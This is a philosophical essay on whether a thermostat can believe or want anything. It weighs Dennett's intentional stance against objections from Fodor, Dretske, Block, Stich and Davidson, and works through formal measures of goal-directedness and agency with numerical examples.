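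If a belief only has to be an inner state that causes something, a thermostat qualifies more clearly than a person does, because we can point to the state. Cold bends the thermostat's metal strip, and the bend starts the furnace. To exclude the thermostat, Fodor needs the stronger version of his view, on which beliefs are sentences in a "language of thought", made of parts that can combine in new ways. The strip has no separate parts that stand for the room and for being cold, so it can't hold a sentence that means the room is cold.

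In *Get Real*, Dennett agrees with Fodor that a brain full of sawdust or jello couldn't sustain beliefs, because something inside has to change state when the beliefs change. But he denies that the pattern we find in behaviour must also appear in the brain. He says that we learned to predict behaviour first and looked for inner causes second, but that the order could have been reversed. If we had found "belief-boxes" in people's heads, and nearly identical ones doing nothing in the cores of redwood trees, we would have had reason to explain the boxes first and treat the behaviour as secondary. We found no such boxes, and we already know that quite different inner workings can produce the same behaviour. Dennett praises the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker for comparing the search for a copy of the pattern in the brain to asking where money-making is located.

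He also doubts that inner sentences would be enough for belief. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat's CYC project consisted of millions of hand-coded statements and a program that drew inferences from them. If storing sentences were enough, CYC should have been an excellent believer. Dennett reported in 1994 that most cognitive scientists considered it a brave attempt at an impossible project.

Dennett argues that rich behaviour doesn't require one particular kind of inner order. This answers the claim that every believer must have an internal copy of the pattern in its behaviour, but it gives little support to the view that thermostats have beliefs. A critic can accept his argument and still deny that a thermostat believes anything, because its behaviour is very limited and it has almost no inner order.

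### How the strip came to control the furnace

Fred Dretske, who denied that magnetic bacteria have full beliefs, asked where an inner state gets its role. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes Dretske as trying to base intentionality, the way beliefs and desires are about things, on learning. We can see why learning might matter by asking why the bend in a thermostat's strip starts the furnace.

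An engineer chose the thermostat's strip because it bends with the temperature, and connected it to the contact for that reason. The link between the bend and the temperature therefore explains what the engineer did. It doesn't explain anything about the thermostat's own history, because the thermostat would close its contact in the same way if she had connected the strip by accident.

A rat, unlike a thermostat, can learn to come when it hears a bell because food has followed the bell in the past. Some state in the rat's brain occurs when the bell rings, and nobody wired that state to control the rat's movements. It came to control them because it occurred with the bell and the bell was followed by food. The fact that the state carries information helps explain why the rat now behaves as it does, so there is more reason to say that the rat comes because of what it believes.

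Bennett would reply that learning is only one way to come to have a goal. An animal born with many ways of getting food could have food as a goal without ever learning anything, if its ancestors had passed those ways on because they worked. Dennett similarly emphasises evolution. An engineer's choice looks like a third way, and it is hard to explain why it should count for less than natural selection, which involves no knowledge of food or rooms. A learning theorist's best answer is that a belief is supposed to belong to the individual, and only learning changes the individual. On this view, a thermostat that learned its heating schedule by trial and error would have a small claim to beliefs about when the family gets up, but not to a belief that the room is too cold.

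### A machine that looks everything up

Block imagined a machine that converses like an intelligent person but only looks up its replies in an enormous table, where somebody has already stored a sensible answer to anything you might type. He meant the example to show that behaving intelligently isn't enough to have a mind, because the machine seems to have none, even though nobody could tell this from what it says.

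The table could never exist. Even if the machine knew only 1,000 words and the conversation lasted only 20 words, the table would have to cover 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

A thermostat's switching rule fits in a lookup table with six rows, one for each combination of three temperature ranges and two furnace states. The output is "on" in three rows and "off" in the other three. If looking up an answer is not thinking, the case for ascribing beliefs to the thermostat looks weak.

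Dennett thinks Block's principle is wrong. A ship's navigator takes tables to sea because other people have already done the hard trigonometry, and using the tables shows foresight. Dennett also supposes that Oscar Wilde lay awake polishing several dozen witty replies and memorised them for later use. We might admire him less, but they would still be his jokes. It makes little difference when someone does the thinking, as long as the results are ready when needed. So if we found that a brilliant talker was using a giant table, we should still conclude that an intelligent agent was at work, though we might not be sure who.

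The engineers who designed the thermostat worked out that the furnace should stay as it is between the two thresholds, and the owner chose 20 degrees. Dennett's reply to Block traces the intelligence behind a lookup table to whoever made the table, and the same reasoning places the intelligence behind the thermostat in these people rather than in the device. Dennett could still say that the thermostat is an intentional system without being intelligent, because we can predict its behavior by treating it as one. But Block's example shows that predicting a thing well doesn't settle whether it does its own thinking.

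### The charge of behaviourism

Brian McLaughlin and John O'Leary-Hawthorne brought these cases together in their essay *Dennett's Logical Behaviorism*. Logical behaviourism is the view that statements about someone's mind are really statements about how she behaves or would behave. If Dennett holds that the right behaviour is what makes something a believer, it should do so in every conceivable case. Block's machine would then have beliefs, and a being with exactly our inner processes but no control over its body would have none. Many philosophers find both results unacceptable.

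Dennett doesn't take seriously cases in which something behaves like a believer but has the wrong insides, and he explains why with a comparison to magnets. We could define magnets as things that attract iron or as things whose atoms are aligned in a certain way. If an object attracted iron without that alignment, a physicist would have much more important things to worry about than whether to call it a magnet, because her whole theory depends on the two properties occurring together. Likewise, if Dennett met a plausible believer with sawdust in its head, he would care much less about what to call it than about the failure of his theory.

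He admits to leaning towards logical behaviourism, because we recognised believers by what they do before we knew anything about their brains, just as people recognised magnets by what they attract. He also concedes that his critics are probably right that his statements about behaviourism contradict each other, since some cover only outward behaviour and others include the activity of inner parts. He had thought the difference didn't matter. For example, two people who differ only in how their nerve cells use potassium won't differ in what they believe.

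The reply about magnets works for imaginary machines, but thermostats are real. Millions of them do one of the things a person in a cold room would do, with almost nothing inside. Dennett can answer that they are not the counterexample he said would refute his theory, because a thermostat's behavior is as limited as its mechanism. This answer saves his theory, but it also means that, under the theory, a thermostat has only as much of a mind as a metal strip and a switch can support.

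### Stich on the ideal of rationality

Dennett's method is to assume that a system believes and wants what it ought to. Stich objects that people don't, and that we describe their failures in terms of beliefs all the time. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich supposes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, rather than that the boy is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. If beliefs by definition followed the rules of reason, this explanation wouldn't make sense.

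Such explanations also matter when we blame people. Stich imagines Oscar, an engineer who must halt any operation that might cause an explosion. He had data that logically implied an equation, and any competent engineer would have recognised the equation as a sign of danger. But nobody could have known the data implied it until six months after the explosion, when a mathematician proved a new theorem. We excuse Oscar because he didn't believe the equation. An ideally rational Oscar would have believed every consequence of his beliefs, so he would have had no excuse.

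Dennett had appealed to evolution to argue that real believers are close to ideal ones. Stich answers that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may do well to avoid every berry like it, even if most of them are harmless. It is also unclear what an organism ought to believe. When a frog sees a fly, it might believe that there is an insect, that there is food, or only that flicking its tongue will bring something tasty into its mouth.

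Dennett could instead let each system have its own permitted shortcomings. In an early paper he compared this to adding a rule to chess that allows up to a certain number of illegal moves per game. Stich still thinks allowing for shortcomings is the better option, but he sees no need to keep the ideal of rationality at all.

A thermostat is closer to ideal rationality than any person is. It never contradicts itself or misses a consequence of what it believes, and we know what it ought to want because the owner set the dial. A definition of belief that fits a thermostat better than it fits a boy selling lemonade seems to have the wrong starting point.

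Stich holds that a belief is an inner state that helps to cause behaviour. When we say that someone believes the room is too cold, we mean that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say sincerely, "The room is too cold." The two states must be similar in, among other things, what a person would infer from them. From "the room is too cold", we might infer that a window is open or that the baby needs a blanket. A thermostat can't infer anything, so we have little reason to give its state the same content as ours.

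But Stich also says that the states need only be similar enough for the purpose of the conversation. If McCarthy's child with the candle needs to know only that heat near the device will stop the furnace, then a state that responds to heat and stops the furnace may be similar enough, though it wouldn't be for almost any other purpose.

Stich has a further argument that beliefs must be inner states. Dennett had granted that we would be unsettled to learn that Martians were remotely controlling some "people" as puppets. But the puppets would behave as predictably as before, so if predictability were enough for having beliefs, the discovery should change nothing. We can apply the same argument to a thermostat. If the box on your wall were a dummy, and a clerk in a distant office read the temperature of your house and switched your furnace on and off, you would predict the box's behavior exactly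 as you do now. But once you knew about the clerk, you would say that the clerk, not the box, thought your house was cold.

In *Get Real*, Dennett treats perfect rationality as an ideal that all believers fall short of. He treats other proposed marks of belief, such as Stich's idea that a real belief can be used in many different inferences, the same way. If these marks were strict requirements, no ordinary person would believe anything. Dennett largely accepts Stich's point about people, but he still measures them against the ideal.

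He compares believers with FM tuners. With a few changes, an engineer can turn a good tuner into something that may be a bad tuner or not a tuner at all, and she won't care which it is. He then asks about a device that can receive only one station. The thermostat seems to be like this device, since it can use its belief that the room is too cold for only one thing. Dennett says that all believers "worthy of the name" approximate the ideal, and he would have trouble showing that the thermostat does.

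### Which objections reject the approach

McCarthy and Dennett both hold that something has beliefs if ascribing them meets the right standard. Three of the objections reject this, because they hold that no such standard could be what makes a belief exist:

- Searle holds that a believer needs something with the same causal powers as a brain, however well we can predict it without them.
- Fodor holds that beliefs are inner states, so that success in prediction is at most evidence for them.
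- McLaughlin and O'Leary-Hawthorne object that behaviour can't be what makes it true that something has beliefs, even if it always accompanies them in practice.

The others leave the approach standing with an extra condition, which a thermostat fails and a language model might or might not meet:

- Bennett requires goals to unite behaviour that no single mechanism covers.
- Dretske requires the system to have learned.
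- Block's example requires the system to work out what to do instead of looking it up.
- Stich replaces the ideal of rationality with similarity to ourselves and requires inner states that cause behaviour. He is the closest of the four to rejecting the approach, but he also thinks that much of what Dennett says is nearly true.

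## Is wanting a matter of degree?

A system can partly meet some of the critics' conditions. It can learn a little or a lot, and a want that satisfies Bennett's unity condition might bring together two or two hundred unrelated pieces of behaviour. So perhaps a thermostat wants a warm room, but only slightly. To assess that idea, we need to know what the thermostat has only a little of, and there are at least four candidates.

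### Four scales

We could measure degrees of wanting by how often predictions based on the want come true. The thermostat does best, because anyone who knows its setting and its band can predict every message it sends. A clam that wants to avoid danger will nearly always shut when something prods it, but its reopening is harder to predict. People often surprise us, even when we know them well. The order reverses if we count how many different predictions succeed, since we can make a great many about a person and only a couple about a thermostat.

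We could instead measure how much ascribing wants simplifies a description, compared with the best description that doesn't mention them. It simplifies nothing for a single thermostat, because the switching rule is shorter. For a clam, a list of the things that make it shut is probably about as good. For a person, we have no practical alternative to ascribing wants.

A want can also be more or less specific. A thermostat's want includes an exact temperature, 20 degrees, while a person may just want the room "nice and warm". But the same device could regulate a water tank, so it is hardly settled what the thermostat wants to be at 20 degrees. A clam's want is less open-ended, though we can't tell whether it wants to avoid predators, being eaten or being touched. A person can want a particular dish from a particular restaurant.

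Systems differ in how many wants they have and in how those wants affect one another. The thermostat has only one want. A clam that stays shut can't feed, so it has to balance safety against food. A person has many wants, and may give up one now to satisfy another next year.

| | Thermostat | Clam | Person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How often predictions come true | Nearly always | Usually | Less often |
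| What the ascription saves | Nothing | A little | A great deal |
| How specific the want is | Exact figure, uncertain subject | Danger of some kind | As specific as a menu |
| How many wants, and how they interact | One | A few that compete | Very many, which the person weighs and plans around |

The problem also arises beyond thermostats, when we compare a chess computer with a clam. Assuming that the computer wants to win saves us far more calculation than ascribing any want to the clam would. But winning is the only thing the computer wants, while the clam has at least two wants that conflict. Whether the computer or the clam wants things more fully depends on which scale we use, and we could combine the scales only by deciding how much weight to give each.

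Dennett describes a series of increasingly complex thermostats, with "no magic moment" at which representation begins, and so treats representation as a matter of degree. More recent writers on AI often assume the same about goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, lists goal-directedness as one of three "pillars of agency", each of which comes in degrees.

### Views on which wanting has a threshold

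In *Rational Animals* (1982), Donald Davidson argued that only a creature with a language can have beliefs, desires or intentions. He thought that these attitudes come only as a set, so nothing could have a single want without other attitudes. He argued that having a belief requires having the concept of belief, which in turn requires having a language.

Davidson supports the first step with an example about surprise. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket and find that there isn't, you are surprised because you notice that your belief was false, and noticing this takes a belief about a belief. For the second step, he argues that we get the idea of a truth independent of what anyone thinks by talking to one another about a shared world. He admits that he doesn't know how to show that this is the only way to get it.

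On this view the thermostat, the clam and a dog are all equally far from wanting anything. *Donald Davidson*, a university course page on the paper, suggests reading it as a defence of Wittgenstein's remark that we can say a dog expects its master to beat it, but not that it expects its master to beat it *tomorrow*. But the remark fits a gradual view just as well, since it shows that the dog's expectations are less specific than ours, which doesn't mean it has none.

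The philosopher Adina Roskies replies in *Davidson on Believers* that "concept of belief" can mean several things, from a full understanding that people have states of mind which may be false to something thinner, such as grasping that there is a way things are, whatever one thinks. She argues, partly from research on children and animals, that Davidson's argument has a false premise on each reading. All the premises are true only if the meaning shifts between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. Also, if a child can learn to talk before she has the concept of belief, Davidson's first step has the awkward implication that she asks for a biscuit without wanting one.

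Other threshold views put the line elsewhere. According to *A Matter of Time* (2026), somebody outside a machine usually specifies its goal, whereas a living thing's most basic goal, to go on existing, comes from its own organisation. A clam seems to pass this test, and a thermostat fails it. But the paper holds that agency in the strong sense also requires adjusting to what has not yet happened.

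*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets an "agenthood minimum" that a thermostat fails to meet, because it compares the temperature with its setting but never weighs how much the difference matters. The thermostat still gets partial credit for feedback, because it senses the effects of its own switching. On this view, agency comes in degrees, but a system must reach a minimum to count as an agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) also denies that a thermostat is a true agent, because it only reacts and can't evaluate alternatives.

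### A blurred line is not a scale

Wanting doesn't have to come in degrees just because nobody can say exactly where it begins. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but everything that is clearly alive is equally alive, so an elephant isn't more alive than a mouse. Similarly, there might be no precise point at which Dennett's improved thermostat starts to want things, even though every system well past the unclear cases wants things in the same full sense.

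Something can be a matter of degree and still have a sharp cutoff. Room temperature is a matter of degree, but the thermostat's contact closes at exactly 19 degrees.

So a threshold theorist can accept that the line is blurred. Children learn to talk gradually, and Davidson could say that for a while there is no fact about whether a child has beliefs. He wouldn't have to say that an eloquent adult believes things more fully than a quiet one. Dretske's view is also a threshold view with a blurred line, since on it no deep fact settles how rich a creature's set of representations must be.

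To show that wanting itself comes in degrees, a gradualist needs an example of two things that both clearly want something, one more fully than the other. The four scales supply many differences between such things, but a critic can say that these are differences in what accompanies wanting, just as a fever can be high or low without the infection being partly present. A gradualist who follows Dennett can reply that wanting is nothing more than the success of the ascription, and success plainly has degrees. The dispute about degrees therefore depends on the dispute about what a want is.

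### An agent or a device?

Several computer scientists have tried to turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two hypotheses about a system from a record of what it sensed and what it did. On the *device* hypothesis, the system follows some rule that links inputs to outputs. On the *agent* hypothesis, it chooses the best action for some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. Each hypothesis covers many possible rules or goals, and its overall probability for the record is a weighted average over them. The two hypotheses start out equally likely, so by Bayes' rule

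P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / [P(record | agent) + P(record | device)].

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle was a device, its next move could depend only on what was in front of it and on its last move. If it was an agent, its goal was to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds in favour of a device were more than a hundred million to one. When it turned each time it met a wall, the odds again strongly favoured a device, although an onlooker might say it wanted to avoid walls. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to one.

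In another run the triangle wandered, taking 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, and the odds in favour of an agent rose to nearly 100,000 to one. The odds rose because the journey was longer and the balloon was harder to reach, so the record contained more evidence. They measure confidence that the triangle is an agent, and the wandering triangle wasn't more of an agent than the direct one.

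Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge" between device and agent. The rule "If temperature is below the command, start heating" describes a device, and the goal "make sure the temperature is close to the command" describes an agent. The two descriptions are about equally simple. If they also predict the same behaviour, the probability that the thermostat is an agent stays near one half however long we watch. It would be a mistake to read this as the thermostat half wanting something, because the probability reflects a tie between the two descriptions.

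By contrast, they think we should readily take the intentional stance towards the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. That part of AlphaGo merely reacts, as the thermostat does, so on their account merely reacting doesn't disqualify a system.

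The result also depends on what each hypothesis allows. One triangle headed for a balloon, then changed course for another. An agent that could change its goal explained this path far better than any device, but a device explained it far better than an agent with a single fixed goal. The comparison also doesn't count the complexity of the agent's method for working out the best action. The earlier comparison of descriptions for the thermostat's log counted every word about beliefs and goals, and there the switching rule came out clearly ahead. Orseau and colleagues accept this sort of dependence and call their probability subjective.

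In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo drop the comparison and ask whether a system's physical workings are consistent with reading its inner states as beliefs and its actions as the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), on systems that behave partly at random, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) continue this work.

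### What if the heater cooled the room?

A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use such cases to argue that we should look at what a system would do if the world worked differently. They define an agent as a system that would change its way of acting if its actions had different effects.

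Their example is a mouse on ice in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can find this out, it will start going left. This change shows that it was going right *because* that led to cheese.

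Suppose someone replaces a heater with a cooler. At 19 degrees the thermostat switches it on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves it on. It doesn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because the designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler. They treat most AI systems trained by trial and error the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished system usually doesn't. If shutting its shell began to attract predators, a single clam would probably keep shutting it, though clams might change over many generations. A person could adapt as soon as someone told her about the cooler.

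This is a yes-or-no test, and on it much of a simple device's purpose comes from its makers, which is close to Searle's view of tools. One weakness is that someone has to label certain variables as the *mechanisms* that govern the others, and the same mouse counts as an agent only if the model includes these labels. Matt MacDermott, who worked on *Discovering Agents*, made this criticism two years later in a paper that replaces the test with a score.

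### Scoring a thermostat

That paper, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, asks how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose the decisions to look at and a goal that they might serve.
2. Work out how a system pursuing that goal would behave at every level of competence, from always choosing worst, through choosing at random, to always choosing best. At each level, assume nothing else about it, so that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible.
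3. Pick the level that predicts the actual choices best.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability it gave to those choices, and subtract what an even guess among the options would have scored.

The score for each choice is the average of ln q − ln(1/n), where q is the probability that the best-fitting model gives to the choice actually made and n is the number of options. It is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and ranges from zero to ln n. Scores for separate choices add up.

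Suppose a thermostat can either heat or not heat, and chooses only when the room reaches 19 or 21 degrees. Its goal is to move the room back towards 20. A perfect thermostat always does this, so the best model gives its choices a probability of 1, and the score is ln 1 − ln ½ = ln 2, or 0.693. If the thermostat makes the wrong choice a tenth of the time, the best model gives the right action a probability of 0.9. The average log probability is then 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325, and the score is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.37.

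| How often it does the right thing | Score per choice (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| Always | 0.69 |
| 90% of the time | 0.37 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| Never | 0.69 |

The values for 80 per cent and for perfection match those that MacDermott and colleagues give for a mouse choosing between left and right. The last row is correct because a thermostat wired backwards, so that it heated a hot house, would be just as predictable from the goal, in reverse. MacDermott and colleagues note that multiplying by a sign would make such scores negative. The lectern scores 0 because it has only one option, and ln 1 is 0.

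So the perfect thermostat gets the highest score possible with two options. A person who controls the heating by hand and makes the wrong choice one time in ten scores about half as much, though she minds the cold and the thermostat doesn't. The highest possible score rises with the number of options, so a chess player who always finds the single best move among 30 scores ln 30, or 3.4 nats, per move. The thermostat's total passes that after five choices. In the steady cold of the earlier example, it switches about 28 times a day, for a total of about 19 nats.

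The score measures predictive success, not how rich a mind is, how many wants a system has or how they interact. MacDermott and colleagues describe a continuous measure as a better fit for the gradualist view than a yes-or-no test, but they also interpret the score as the amount of *evidence* that behaviour is goal-directed. Evidence can accumulate for something that is simply true or false, so a threshold theorist could use the same score.

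### What the score depends on

The thermostat's score of 0.69 depends on counting only the moments when it switches. If we treat every minute as a choice, knowing whether the room is above or below 20 degrees doesn't help us predict whether the furnace is on, as we saw in the thermostat's log. The thermostat does the "right" thing in only half of the minutes, so the same device, working normally, scores exactly 0.

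MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. At one extreme, anything that behaves without randomness gets the highest possible score if we take its own actions as the goal, so a thermostat would get that score for opening and closing its contact.

The score also depends on the choice of goal. In one experiment, an agent in a windy grid had to reach a corner without going over a cliff. The best strategy scored 37.8 when the goal was one square, 21.4 when either of two squares would do, and 16.8 with three, because doing well at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. When the program searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 35, because the agent always went to the nearest squares and so appeared to want only those.

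Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this sort of ambiguity is everywhere. Does the mouse want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry? Would it still go if it had to wait to eat the cheese? They conclude that a score shows how well a formal model fits a system and can't objectively measure goal-directedness.

They also object that the method fails to separate wanting something from being able to get it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. If someone cuts the wires between a thermostat and its furnace, the thermostat's score for warming the room drops from 0.69 to 0. A score of 0 may seem right for the thermostat, although McCarthy would still have said that it knew the room was too cold. It is wrong for a person locked out of her house, who still wants to be inside.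 Difficulty has a similar but milder effect. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent's moves became less optimal as grids grew larger and more cluttered, which need not mean that it wanted to reach the goal any less.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise the point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. To decide whether a system is an agent, we must choose where the system ends, which variables could cause its actions, which goals count as meaningful and which changes count as adapting. They call these choices a reference frame and say each one is arbitrary. Without some rule about which goals are meaningful, for example, even a rock would count as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

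Calling the choice of frame arbitrary seems too strong. A hill's height depends on whether we measure from the sea or the valley floor, but once we have chosen, which of two hills is higher doesn't depend on us. There can also be good reasons to choose one frame over another. Following Dennett, Abel and colleagues suggest we might pick frames by how well they let us predict and explain. For the thermostat, this would favour the frame in which it chooses only at 19 and 21 degrees, because in the minute-by-minute frame the goal of 20 degrees doesn't help us predict anything.

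## Is wanting only a predictive convenience?

If we ascribe wants to a system only because doing so helps us predict it, someone who could predict it without them would have no reason to mention them. An engineer can already predict a thermostat this way. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* traces the problem to Dennett's reason for not ascribing beliefs and wants to a lectern: we don't *need* the intentional stance to predict it. What we need depends on how clever we are, so a clever enough being could predict us without the intentional stance, as the engineer does the thermostat.

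### What the Martians miss

Nozick's imagined Martians see Wall Street as a mass of particles. They can calculate days ahead which ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average, without ever supposing that anyone wants to buy anything. Dennett grants them this ability but argues that they would still miss something objective about us.

Dennett's example is a broker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers and vocal cords will move. But he could have dialled with the other hand or used different words, or a colleague could have made the call, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Dennett compares the order to a spark plug. Various devices fit the socket and run the engine equally well, and someone who doesn't know this doesn't understand the engine, however exactly she can describe the plug. The Martians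 could work out the effects of each alternative movement one at a time without knowing that they are all ways of ordering the shares.

Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She calls the caller "dear", asks about coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks for a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but he has to calculate the car's whole journey, including the braking five miles away that prevents a collision. The Earthling's success looks like magic to him because he can't see how she knew that the person who got out at the shop would get back in.

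She could know because the outcome didn't depend on most of what the Martian calculated. If the shop had been closed, the driver would probably have tried another one. Dennett opens his lecture with Somerset Maugham's fable of a servant who flees from Death in Baghdad to Samarra, where Death was expecting him. Dennett calls fatalists, who think that things turn out the same whatever people do, *almost* right. What people do does matter, but people who want something adjust to whatever gets in their way, and many different routes therefore lead to the same result.

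A member of the Oxford audience objected that the Martian could have calculated the Earthling's prediction too. Dennett agrees, but compares the Martian to someone watching words appear on a Ouija board. The Martian would know which sentence was coming and still be baffled that someone with so little information had produced a true one.

Dennett himself points out a worse flaw. The Martian is competing with the Earthling, so he already treats her as someone who has beliefs and wants to win. Dennett suggests fixing this by disguising her as a Martian, but he also concludes that beings who observe, theorise and predict must see *themselves* as having beliefs and wants, even if they fail to see us that way.

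One reason to doubt that all wanting is only a predictive convenience is that a convenience has to be convenient for somebody, and that person must want to predict something. A critic could reply that the predictor's want is also just a convenient way of predicting her, but then someone else must want to predict her. A thermostat predicts nothing, so this argument doesn't apply to it, and its want could still be only a convenience for us.

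### The same contest with a thermostat

Suppose the Martian and the Earthling now watch a house with a thermostat set to 20 degrees. On a January evening, the Earthling predicts that the room will be within about a degree of 20 at midnight. The Martian reaches the same answer by calculating the draughts, the heat from the guests and how long somebody leaves the back door open. The Earthling's prediction would also have been right with different guests and a different wind. So the thermostat, too, produces a pattern that the Martian misses.

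An engineer can describe the pattern in a thermostat's behaviour without the word "wants". Dennett says that we can describe the patterns in human behaviour from the intentional stance "and only from that stance", but that restriction doesn't hold for the thermostat. A rule of about ten words describes what the thermostat does, while nobody has a rule for Mrs Gardner's caller that covers closed shops and blocked roads without mentioning what the caller wants.

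We can choose whether to take the intentional stance towards a thermostat, but how well it would work is an objective matter. Whether it is worth taking depends on what else we know and how fast we can calculate. Orseau and colleagues define agency by whether the stance is worth taking. They hold that whether a system is an agent or a device is relative to the observer, because it depends on her prior knowledge and on how efficiently she can use each kind of explanation. A thermostat can then be an agent for a child and a device for an engineer, even if both predict the same behaviour.

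If we go by the length of descriptions, as with the thermostat's log, whether we need to ascribe wants depends less on the observer. A Martian with unlimited calculating power could use a description of the broker in terms of particles, but that description would still be long. So our wants are not dispensable just because Martians could do without them, while the thermostat's want is dispensable even for people who have never heard of the switching rule. Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, similarly makes patterns less dependent on particular observers. He counts a pattern as real if some observer could in principle recognise it, and allows that observer to be as large as the whole universe.

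### Jones, Brown and Ella

Two objective patterns can fit the same data, and we still have to choose between them. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts that noise will often make him wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his more complicated pattern fails only 5 per cent of the time. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he would be broke if it were an illusion.

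Suppose they bet a pound each time at even odds, and Jones is right 75% of the time and Brown 95%. Jones gains 50p a bet on average and Brown gains 90p. But if Brown's calculations take twice as long, Jones makes a pound in the time Brown makes 90p. Dennett thinks evolution has usually made such choices for us. For example, a bird that eats insects tracks them one by one, while an anteater just averages over an area full of ants.

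Brown's pattern here only adds detail to Jones's. The harder case is a person, Ella. Brown and Jones each ascribe a set of beliefs and desires to her, and the two sets agree in outline but not point for point. Suppose they make 100 yes-or-no predictions about her, with these results:

| | Jones right | Jones wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brown right | 70 | 10 |
| Brown wrong | 10 | 10 |

Each of them is right 80 times. If there is no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can use the other's successes to improve his own account.

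In Dennett's example of a momentous disagreement, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett denies that her suicide would show that Brown understood her and Jones didn't. Jones can blame his failure on noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. In the last moments the evidence would swing towards Brown. But Dennett says that anyone who followed events that closely in advance would have left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance, and that there would have been similar warning signs before Brown's own mistakes.

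Dennett thinks some interpretations are wrong. Someone who insists that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, and then needs another story to explain why she thought so, has misinterpreted her. But he claims that two interpretations could both be compact and reliable over the long run and still conflict on a crucial case, and that there would then be no deeper fact about which one describes her real beliefs.

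Brown understands Ella better if a prediction about someone's life should count for more than a prediction about her dinner. That extra weight comes from what matters to us, which fits Dennett's conclusion that the choice between the patterns is up to the observer.

Brown and Jones also agree about most of Ella's wants. In the table, they are right in 70 of the 80 cases where they agree, or 87.5 per cent. Where they disagree, choosing between their predictions is no better than tossing a coin. McCarthy would credit a machine with a belief only if every reasonably good interpretation did so. The same rule would give Ella the wants that both men ascribe to her and leave the others unsettled. Her case does not refute McCarthy's argument from cryptograms that two very different interpretations of a complicated system will almost never both work, because Brown's and Jones's interpretations are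 broadly similar.

### Could something inside Ella settle it?

Fodor would say that something inside Ella makes one interpretation right, or both wrong. If sentences in her brain produce her behaviour, we can settle the question by finding out what those sentences are. Dennett admits that his argument works only if Fodor's explanation is mistaken.

It is hard to see how such a clear pattern could appear in behaviour unless an inner process produced it, which favours Fodor's view. A program made the earlier frames of dots this way, by printing perfect bars and then adding noise. Dennett answers with frames made almost the opposite way. He starts with black dots scattered most thickly around five centres, with no edges anywhere. A program then picks a column of three dots at random, makes all three match the majority, and repeats this many times. Fairly sharp bars appear, although nothing in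 the process specifies where a bar should begin. Dennett and the philosopher Paul Churchland suspect that words similarly create much of the sharpness of "she wants the lobster", because a person has to say one thing or another even if her brain state is much less definite.

Even by looking inside a thermostat, we can't settle whether the child's candle gives it a false belief about the temperature of the room or a true belief about the temperature of its own strip. Both interpretations predict every movement of the contact, so they differ only on whether the thermostat has made a mistake. Dennett mentions a similar case, in which two people predict a machine's behaviour identically but interpret it as running different programs, and so disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He says the question of which program it is really running has no answer.

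### Fahrenheit and Celsius

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that two different manuals for translating a language could both fit everything its speakers do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the general thesis is that there is never just one correct way to determine what people mean and believe. Davidson and Dennett both accept a version of this, but Davidson thinks it doesn't make beliefs and wants less real.

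In *The Myth of the Subjective*, Davidson compares states of mind to sunburn. We call a patch of skin sunburned because of what the sun did to it, but the burn is on the person's body. Similarly, we may have to mention things outside a person to say what she believes, but the belief is still a state of hers.

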